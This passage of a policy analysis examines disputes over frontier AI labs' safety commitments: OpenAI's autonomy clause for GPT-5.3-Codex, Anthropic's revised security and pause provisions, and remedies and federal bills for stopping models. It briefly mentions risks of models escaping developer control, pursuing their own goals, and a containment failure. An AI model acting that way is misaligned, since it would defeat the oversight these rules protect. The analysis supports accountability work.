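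The appendix suggests a third reading, under which the requirement applied to GPT-5.3-Codex but OpenAI could have met it by showing that the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI would have needed to make that case in a formal Safeguards Report, and the appendix suggests long-range autonomy tests as evidence. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests of this kind.

OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so it isn't conclusive. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the 2025 version, described thresholds that "map to specific operational commitments", which makes it harder to dismiss the requirements as mere guidelines. Gallagher reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, like Encode's Nathan Calvin, found the clause unambiguous. That slightly overstates how clear it is, but theirs is the better reading of the text.

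Even on OpenAI's reading, someone has to decide what to do when nobody can measure autonomy well. In the system card, OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, but treated autonomy as absent because it had no evidence of it.

The two abilities also overlap. OpenAI's own example of long-range autonomy is a cyberattack carried out without human direction, and the company could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate cyber operations from start to finish. A model that could do that would meet much of the definition of autonomy, though it might not be able to trick people when an attack depends on doing so.

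The test results were mixed. OpenAI reported that the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that it was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

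### The same clause before four deciders

The comparison below examines how each decider's powers and habits would affect its reading of unclear wording, and does not predict any actual ruling. It assumes that the monitor works under a court order requiring OpenAI to follow its framework.

| Decider | What it could see | Rule it would probably use | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board | Drafts, internal messages and the staff who wrote the clause | Intent | No breach if the drafts support OpenAI |
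| Outside auditor | Records its contract covers, such as safeguard reports and deployment data | Plain meaning | Non-compliance with the text, with OpenAI's reading noted |
| Attorney general before a court | Subpoenaed drafts and testimony under oath | Text, then intent, then against the drafter | Uncertain, but leaning toward a breach |
| Monitor | The draft system card, logs and the model itself | The cautious reading until the judge rules | Safeguards or better tests before release |

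The board would have the best evidence of intent, but it would also be closest to the people who supplied that evidence. If the drafts did not settle the question, directors would probably defer to the Safety Advisory Group, whose experts had already endorsed the company's view that the model lacked autonomy. The directors could still demand safeguards without finding a breach.

An auditor would prefer to rely on the written text, since it has no special skill at working out what the drafters meant. It would reach a different result if OpenAI had given it a list of controls that already assumed the narrower reading. It would also check whether the internal use was "large-scale". OpenAI said its monitoring covered all internal use of its Codex coding tools through standard software, which suggests the use was large-scale.

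In court, the state would first have to show that the Preparedness Framework was the document SB 53 required OpenAI to follow in February 2026. OpenAI might then argue that it is unfair to penalize a company for breaking an unclear rule, though that argument is weaker than usual when the company wrote the rule. Under the Unfair Competition Law's ban on fraud, the public's likely understanding of the wording would matter more than what the drafters meant.

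The monitor differs from the others mainly in timing. It could raise the question while OpenAI was still preparing the release, and the company might then add safeguards or test autonomy properly and avoid a breach. The other three could judge the same facts months later and disagree. OpenAI had already conceded that its monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on internal deployment, so they would be arguing about whether it needed to be adequate.

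### Clarifying a rule after relying on it

OpenAI announced its narrower reading in the system card for the model whose compliance depended on it. The card is useful evidence of what the company thought in February 2026, but weak evidence of what it meant by the commitment in April 2025. If a company's own clarification settled the matter, the company could excuse almost any breach by saying its commitment had been misunderstood.

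OpenAI promised to fix the wording in a later version of the Preparedness Framework. It was still preparing that version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In the meantime, it had published the Frontier Governance Framework as its SB 53 document, which doesn't contain the disputed clause. A regulator enforcing that framework would have no rule linking High cyber capability to misalignment safeguards.

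Anthropic handled an ambiguity better in April 2026. Readers had noticed that its threshold for automated AI research, a doubling in the rate of progress, could refer either to overall AI capabilities or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic amended the policy itself, but it published a marked-up copy and explained which reading it had rejected. It chose progress in overall capabilities, which gave it more room. That threshold is probably harder for a model to reach, since researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computers.

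Frequent amendments also create a practical problem. Anthropic brought four versions of its policy into effect between February 24 and May 26, 2026. Anyone investigating a breach from that period would first have to establish when the act took place to know which version applied.

### Anthropic's narrower security standard

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed a footnote about its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to prevent theft of its models' weights. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered, meaning very capable employees working for a foreign state, willingly or not. Version 2.2 of the policy excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision.

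Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for the first time, for its new model Claude Opus 4. The narrower wording therefore took effect just before the standard first applied to a model.

There is a reasonable case for the change. A skilled employee with legitimate access is among the hardest thieves to stop, and a company that commits to a level of protection it can't provide misleads people. The change also wasn't retroactive, because Anthropic did not yet have to meet the standard.

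Whether it was an escape depends on whether Anthropic's security on May 22 would have satisfied the old footnote, which outsiders don't know. If it would have, the change made little difference that day, but if not, Anthropic avoided having to choose between delaying a major model and breaking its policy. In its public log of changes, Anthropic describes the new exclusion but gives no reason for it, and refers readers to the policy's own changelog for details. An auditor with access to the security assessments could have determined whether Anthropic met the old requirement.

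### The end of the pause commitment

Anthropic made a much larger change on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped a commitment from earlier versions to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic also moved some demanding future measures, such as security strong enough to stop theft by foreign states, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. It kept its existing safeguards.

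The old commitment was never absolute. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second, it broadened the exception to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. If Anthropic used that exception, it would have had to invest heavily in urging the US government to regulate the risk.

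Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rewrite. It said that pausing while competitors continued would leave it unable to do safety research, and that the old policy discouraged honest assessments, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could force a very expensive response. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, as describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

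Critics reply that a safety commitment is most valuable when it is hard to keep. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic let people believe the pause commitment was binding. They worry that other labs will copy the weaker promises but not the new Risk Reports and safety roadmap that Anthropic introduced with them. They also think Anthropic could have made new commitments that were easy to keep, such as requiring the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability.

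The old policy had a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to make a positive case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. On February 10, Anthropic found it hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed this threshold. Two weeks later, it removed the threshold and kept only a higher one, so it no longer had to make that case for later models.

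Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to the rewrite but came to view it more favorably. As they see it, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, kept the promise and used its exception, or dropped the promise and explained why. They prefer the last, because a company relying on the exception would have been tempted to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. This is a persuasive argument that dropping the promise was more honest, but it doesn't restore the protection people thought they had.

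A company that repeals a rule before it applies has not broken it, so a compliance review would find no breach. Even the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Nolan that SB 53 lets companies change their safety plans as needed, as long as they don't violate them or lie about them. Someone still has to judge whether the company made a change in good faith.

### Telling a revision from an escape

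Four tests would help show whether a company is legitimately revising a commitment or evading it. They matter most when the company weakens a commitment, since there is little reason to delay a stricter one.

A lab should publish any change to its safety commitments before the change takes effect. SB 53 allows a lab to publish a material change up to 30 days afterwards. Requiring publication 30 days beforehand instead would give staff, regulators and critics a month to object. A lab might need to drop a rule at once if following it turned out to be dangerous, but such an emergency change could expire unless the lab confirmed it through the normal process.

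A company that rewords a commitment should say whether its current models, and the next one it plans to release, would have complied with the old wording, because a general explanation that the science has moved on is too easy to give. Outsiders would have learned most of what they wanted to know about Anthropic's security footnote if Anthropic had said this.

The text in force when the company acted should apply, and a later clarification should count only as evidence of what that text meant. To keep the rules from changing halfway through testing, a model could stay under the version that applied when its final safety tests began, unless the new version is stricter.

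Someone with no financial stake in the next release should have to consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is financially independent, could do this. At OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee sees material updates to the Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", but that wording does not require its consent.

| Test | OpenAI's note, February 2026 | Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 |
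|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Published with the model | Eight days before the standard applied | Published the day it took effect |
| Reasons | A statement of what OpenAI had meant | Called minor, with no reason in the public log | Detailed and public |
| Retroactive effect | Yes, if it decides the dispute | No | No, but it removed a threshold that was hard to rule out |
| Outside consent | None disclosed | None disclosed | None disclosed |

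OpenAI's note is the worst case because the company used it to defend a decision it had already made under the old text. An examiner should give it no more weight than any other statement by a party to a dispute. Anthropic's Version 3.0 was a far bigger retreat, but the company made it openly and defended it at length, so it looks more like a revision than an attempt to escape a commitment. Of its changes, removing the lower research threshold most needed someone else's agreement.

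If these tests were too strict, labs would hesitate to promise anything they might later regret. Consent should therefore be quick, and the person giving it should ask only whether the company has good reasons for the change and has been honest about them. Whether to release the next model is a separate question, and a lab that has to argue for both at once will be tempted to change the rule so that the model complies.

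## What should follow when a breach is found

The response to a breach should depend on whether it involves late paperwork, a missing safeguard or concealment. Late paperwork seldom endangers anyone by itself, and the company can fix it by publishing the documents. A missing safeguard leaves people exposed until it is in place, so limiting the exposure should come before deciding who was at fault. Concealment is usually the worst, because it prevents everyone else from responding. A company that backdates a late report has arguably done something more serious than one that openly runs a weak safeguard for a week.

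The boundaries between kinds of breach are not always clear. A late report about a finished test is only a paperwork failure, but a late test may mean that nobody knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. A company that overlooked its own breach was careless but didn't conceal it, so before finding concealment, a decider has to establish who knew about the breach, when they knew, and what they then said or withheld.

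### From a correction to a court order

The table lists six consequences, roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Consequence | Who can impose it today | Breach it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The company's executives or board | Late or incomplete paperwork |
| Public disclosure | The company, or an outside reviewer whose contract allows it | A lapse that misled people about a model's safety |
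| Delay of a release or training run | The company's executives or board, including OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | A missing safeguard that the company can supply within weeks |
| Fine | A California court, if the attorney general sues, or the European Commission | Careless or repeated breaches, and concealment |
| Imposed monitor | A judge, or prosecutors through a settlement | Repeated or concealed breaches, after which nobody can rely on the company's own account |
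| Court-ordered halt | A judge, through an injunction | A dangerous missing safeguard that the company refuses to supply |

Each of these remedies can backfire. A company told to correct a breach may change the rule instead of its conduct. Anthropic responded to its late tests in 2024 partly by allowing more time between tests, which may have been sensible once but would be bad to do routinely. With a dated public log of every lapse and how it was fixed, outsiders could see whether the same thing kept happening.

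Disclosure can show attackers where a safeguard is weak, so a company may have to withhold the technical details until it fixes the problem. A company might also bury a serious admission among dozens of trivial ones, so the log should list missing safeguards separately from missed deadlines.

Delaying a release does nothing about a model the company is already using internally, like the main one in the Hugging Face attack. If the missing safeguard is supposed to contain a model during training or testing, the company has to stop that work instead. Staff may also rush a safeguard to meet the new launch date, which is a reason to make the release depend on a test result.

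A company may treat a small fine as the price of breaking a rule. Imposing a monitor takes up the time of evaluators, who are scarce, and the improvement that researchers have measured under monitors seems to fade after the monitors leave.

A halt can hurt people who rely on the model, such as security teams using it to repair software, and they may switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards. A judge can reduce the damage by stopping only the dangerous activity, for example cyber tests on an insecure network. The order should also require the company to keep the model available for outside tests, which OpenAI did not do after the Hugging Face attack.

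Public bodies other than courts can also take a model away from its users. The European Commission can order one off the European market. The US government has no law designed for this, but in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare. They became available again on July 1.

### What a breach costs and what it earns

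Whether a fine is harsher than a delay depends on the size of the fine. Suppose a company has $20 billion in yearly revenue. A $1 million fine, the maximum for one violation of SB 53, is 0.005 percent of that, or 26 minutes of revenue. A fine of 3 percent, the European maximum for a company this large, is $600 million, compared with about $385 million in weekly revenue.

Suppose the company has promised a safeguard that needs four more weeks of work. The new model is otherwise ready and will raise revenue by 10 percent, or about $38.5 million a week. If the company releases the model now without the safeguard, it gains about $154 million, ignoring running costs.

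The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. For comparison, the last column treats the loss of a week's revenue as a penalty.

| Chance of paying | $1 million fine | $600 million fine | Loss of one week's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $50,000 | $30 million | $19 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million | $38 million |
| 25% | $250,000 | $150 million | $96 million |
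| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million | $192 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million | $385 million |

The $1 million fine would not deter this company even if the company were certain to pay it, because the gain is 154 times as large. The $600 million fine would deter it only if the chance of paying were above about 26 percent. If that chance were 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion, nearly 8 percent of revenue.

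A company is also less likely to pay a fine than to be detected. If outsiders have a 50 percent chance of noticing the breach, and the authorities then have a 50 percent chance of proving it, the company pays one time in four. Even if the fine is always the maximum, the expected penalty is $150 million, slightly less than the company gained.

Counting violations by the day would raise the total. The main AI safety bill before Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to follow their own frameworks and treat each day of a continuing violation as a separate one, with a penalty of up to $1 million each. Four weeks without the safeguard would cost up to $28 million and a full year up to $365 million, which would give the company a growing reason to finish the work. But a report published four weeks late could also cost up to $28 million,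 so judges would have to use their discretion to penalize late paperwork less than missing safeguards. The bill itself sets a lower penalty for one kind of paperwork, $10,000 a day for a developer that fails to keep its registration current.

This arithmetic leaves out reputation, which may matter more than the fine. If the breach drove away customers worth 1 percent of revenue, the company would lose $200 million a year. The arithmetic also leaves out New York's tripled maximum fine for repeated violations, as well as injunctions. If a court stopped sales of the new model, it would cost the company $38.5 million a week. Stopping sales of all its products would cost ten times as much.

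Other omissions make the penalties look stronger than they are. The executives who chose the early release may have left before anyone fines the company. The company also compares the fine with its own gain, not with the harm to the public, which could be far larger than either.

In this simple model, doubling the chance that a company pays a fine deters it as much as doubling the fine. A good auditor could therefore deter breaches as much as a much higher statutory maximum fine would, provided the company doesn't respond by hiding more.

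### Penalties and candor

Companies hold most of the evidence about their own breaches, so a harsher penalty can lower the chance of detection. Suppose the fine is $200 million and half of all breaches are detected, which makes the expected penalty $100 million. If the legislature triples the fine to $600 million, and frightened staff write less down so that only a tenth of breaches are detected, the expected penalty falls to $60 million. Nobody has measured this effect at AI labs, though California has already used OpenAI's own publications against the company.

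One remedy is to reduce the fine for a company that reports its own breach, and the discount has to be large when detection is unlikely. Suppose a company finds a breach and thinks it has a 20 percent chance of being fined $600 million if it stays silent. The expected cost of silence is $120 million, so a company that cares only about money will report the breach only if the reduced fine is lower than that, which requires a discount of more than 80 percent. If concealment doubled the fine to $1.2 billion, the expected cost of silence would be $240 million, and a discount of just over 60 percent from the original $600 million would be enough.

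Credit for confessing can also reward a deliberate breach. The company that gained $154 million from its early release could confess, pay $120 million and still be $34 million ahead. The company should also have to give up the gain, with the discount applying only to the fine. But confessing would then cost $154 million even with no fine, while staying silent would cost about $151 million, so the company would stay silent. Doubling the fine for concealment would raise the cost of silence to about $271 million, making confession cheaper.

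These figures support a modest penalty for an honest lapse and a severe one for hiding a lapse. The Justice Department already works partly this way, since it doesn't require monitors for companies that report their own misconduct and cooperate fully. To earn the lighter penalty, an AI lab should have to disclose the breach before learning that someone else has found it, hand over the evidence, and repair the safeguard.

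Heavy fines may also lead companies to promise less. Minimum standards limit how much they can weaken their commitments. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic argued that without the law's transparency requirements, labs might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete. But SB 53 lets each company decide most of what goes in its framework. The FRONTIER Act would require a new official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment and review them every year.

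A mandatory minimum does not stop a lab from deleting promises that go beyond it, which are the ones a cautious lawyer would remove. A regulator could reserve the heaviest fines for concealment and failures to meet the minimum. Correction and disclosure would usually be enough for an honest failure to keep a more ambitious promise, unless the failure put people in danger.

Whistleblower protection also helps by making detection depend less on what executives choose to reveal. If protected employees raised the chance of discovery from 20 to 40 percent, the expected penalty for hiding a breach would double. The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public report a serious safety incident to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it would not protect them from retaliation. An engineer fired for making such a report would have to rely on other laws, such as SB 53, which does not cover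 contractors.

### Who could stop a model under the federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act is the most developed federal proposal. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was introduced and referred to two House committees on July 23. If it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

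The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It sets the same scale of harm as SB 53. An order would normally also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a lab could not avoid the order by renaming the model.

Outside evaluators would supply some of the evidence. The largest developers would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Commerce Department to report at least every six months on whether their safeguards are adequate. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary.

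Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on October 16, would instead have a judge decide. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft covers only foreseeable, imminent risks from bioweapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control.

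| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | Secretary of commerce | Federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions it |
| How a court treats the department's view | It can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful | It decides every question "without deference" |
| Who approves evaluators | Commerce Department, through licenses | Nobody, since evaluators register and certify themselves |
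| Power to set stricter standards later | Commerce Department | Congress only |

Safety advocates criticized the draft. Encode's Nathan Calvin objected that it would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model might do, but not the harm of leaving it available. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nat Purser of AVERI argued that a law overriding state rules should at least create federal rules that can change with the technology.

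Hashim also considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, failures to contain a model, and automated AI research. Anthropic's preference for a judge is understandable, since the company lost the use of its best models for weeks on an official's order. But that preference fits poorly with the company's call in June for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

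Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft left out some of what the company wanted, partly because the company was still working out how to turn its newer ideas into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this defense, arguing that the company was offering lawmakers a compromise with bad terms. Cimino also said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it.

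Anthropic's chief executive went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlined legislation built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside labs, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and slower development overall. The legislation would let the government block risky training before a dangerous model existed. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

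*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the outline was received coldly outside Anthropic. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning a company shapes the rules to its own advantage. That suspicion is natural when a leading lab proposes rules for its competitors, but a power to block training would apply to Anthropic too.

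The FRONTIER Act has critics on both sides. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June version did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That version would have overridden state laws for three years, while the bill introduced in July sets no end date for the override. After the Hugging Face attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). On the other side, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, favors light regulation and points out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

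The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act and the blocking power in Anthropic's draft both depend on danger, not on a breach. A lab could have a model blocked even if it had followed its framework, and could keep selling one after ignoring its framework if no catastrophe was imminent. Neither power would have been much use in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where the accusers alleged a missing safeguard but not an impending disaster.

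A less prominent part of the FRONTIER Act would be more useful for breaches, because it would let the US attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, ask a court to make a developer comply with its own framework. If the developer had promised in that framework not to release a model without a certain safeguard, a judge could presumably stop the release without finding that a catastrophe was near. The developer would also need an independent compliance audit every year, so an attorney general could start from the audit's findings.

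States would lose some of their own powers in exchange. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws the bill is meant to override. The bill would preserve general laws that do not target AI developers, so California could probably still bring cases like its current suit against OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law.

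### Urgent orders and appeals

Anyone with the power to stop a model will sometimes have to do so before the facts are clear. In the earlier example, delaying the new model by a week would cost the company $38.5 million. Counting only money, the delay is worthwhile if it has more than about a 4 percent chance of preventing $1 billion in damage. Someone who waited until a breach was more likely than not would often act too late.

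The FRONTIER Act would let the secretary issue a provisional order that takes effect as soon as the company receives it. The secretary would normally have to give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent, as long as the secretary gave the reasons in writing. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Commerce Department would have to show the company its evidence and justify the order.

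A provisional order would expire after 45 days at most, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To continue after that, the secretary would need to make a full written finding and issue a final order. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The company could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington, D.C., but the order would stay in force unless the court suspended it.

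The weak point is the first 45 days, when no court could review the order unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. The department that issued the order would also hold the hearing. An order against the new model in the example would cost about $247 million over those 45 days, and if the secretary then let it expire, the company might never get a ruling on whether it was lawful. An administration could use such orders to punish a lab it disliked. Letting a judge review the order within a week, while it stayed in force, would reduce that risk without exposing the public to the model.

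The same approach would work for an ordinary breach. A board committee that sees evidence of a missing safeguard could hold the release for a week before anyone decides what the framework required, and a monitor could ask the judge to order the same hold. The hold should end automatically unless someone gives written reasons to extend it.

Other consequences can usually wait for an appeal. Collecting a fine a year later does little harm, and a company can recover one it should not have paid. Publishing an adverse finding is much harder to undo, so the company should have a few days to correct factual errors first, unless users need the warning immediately.
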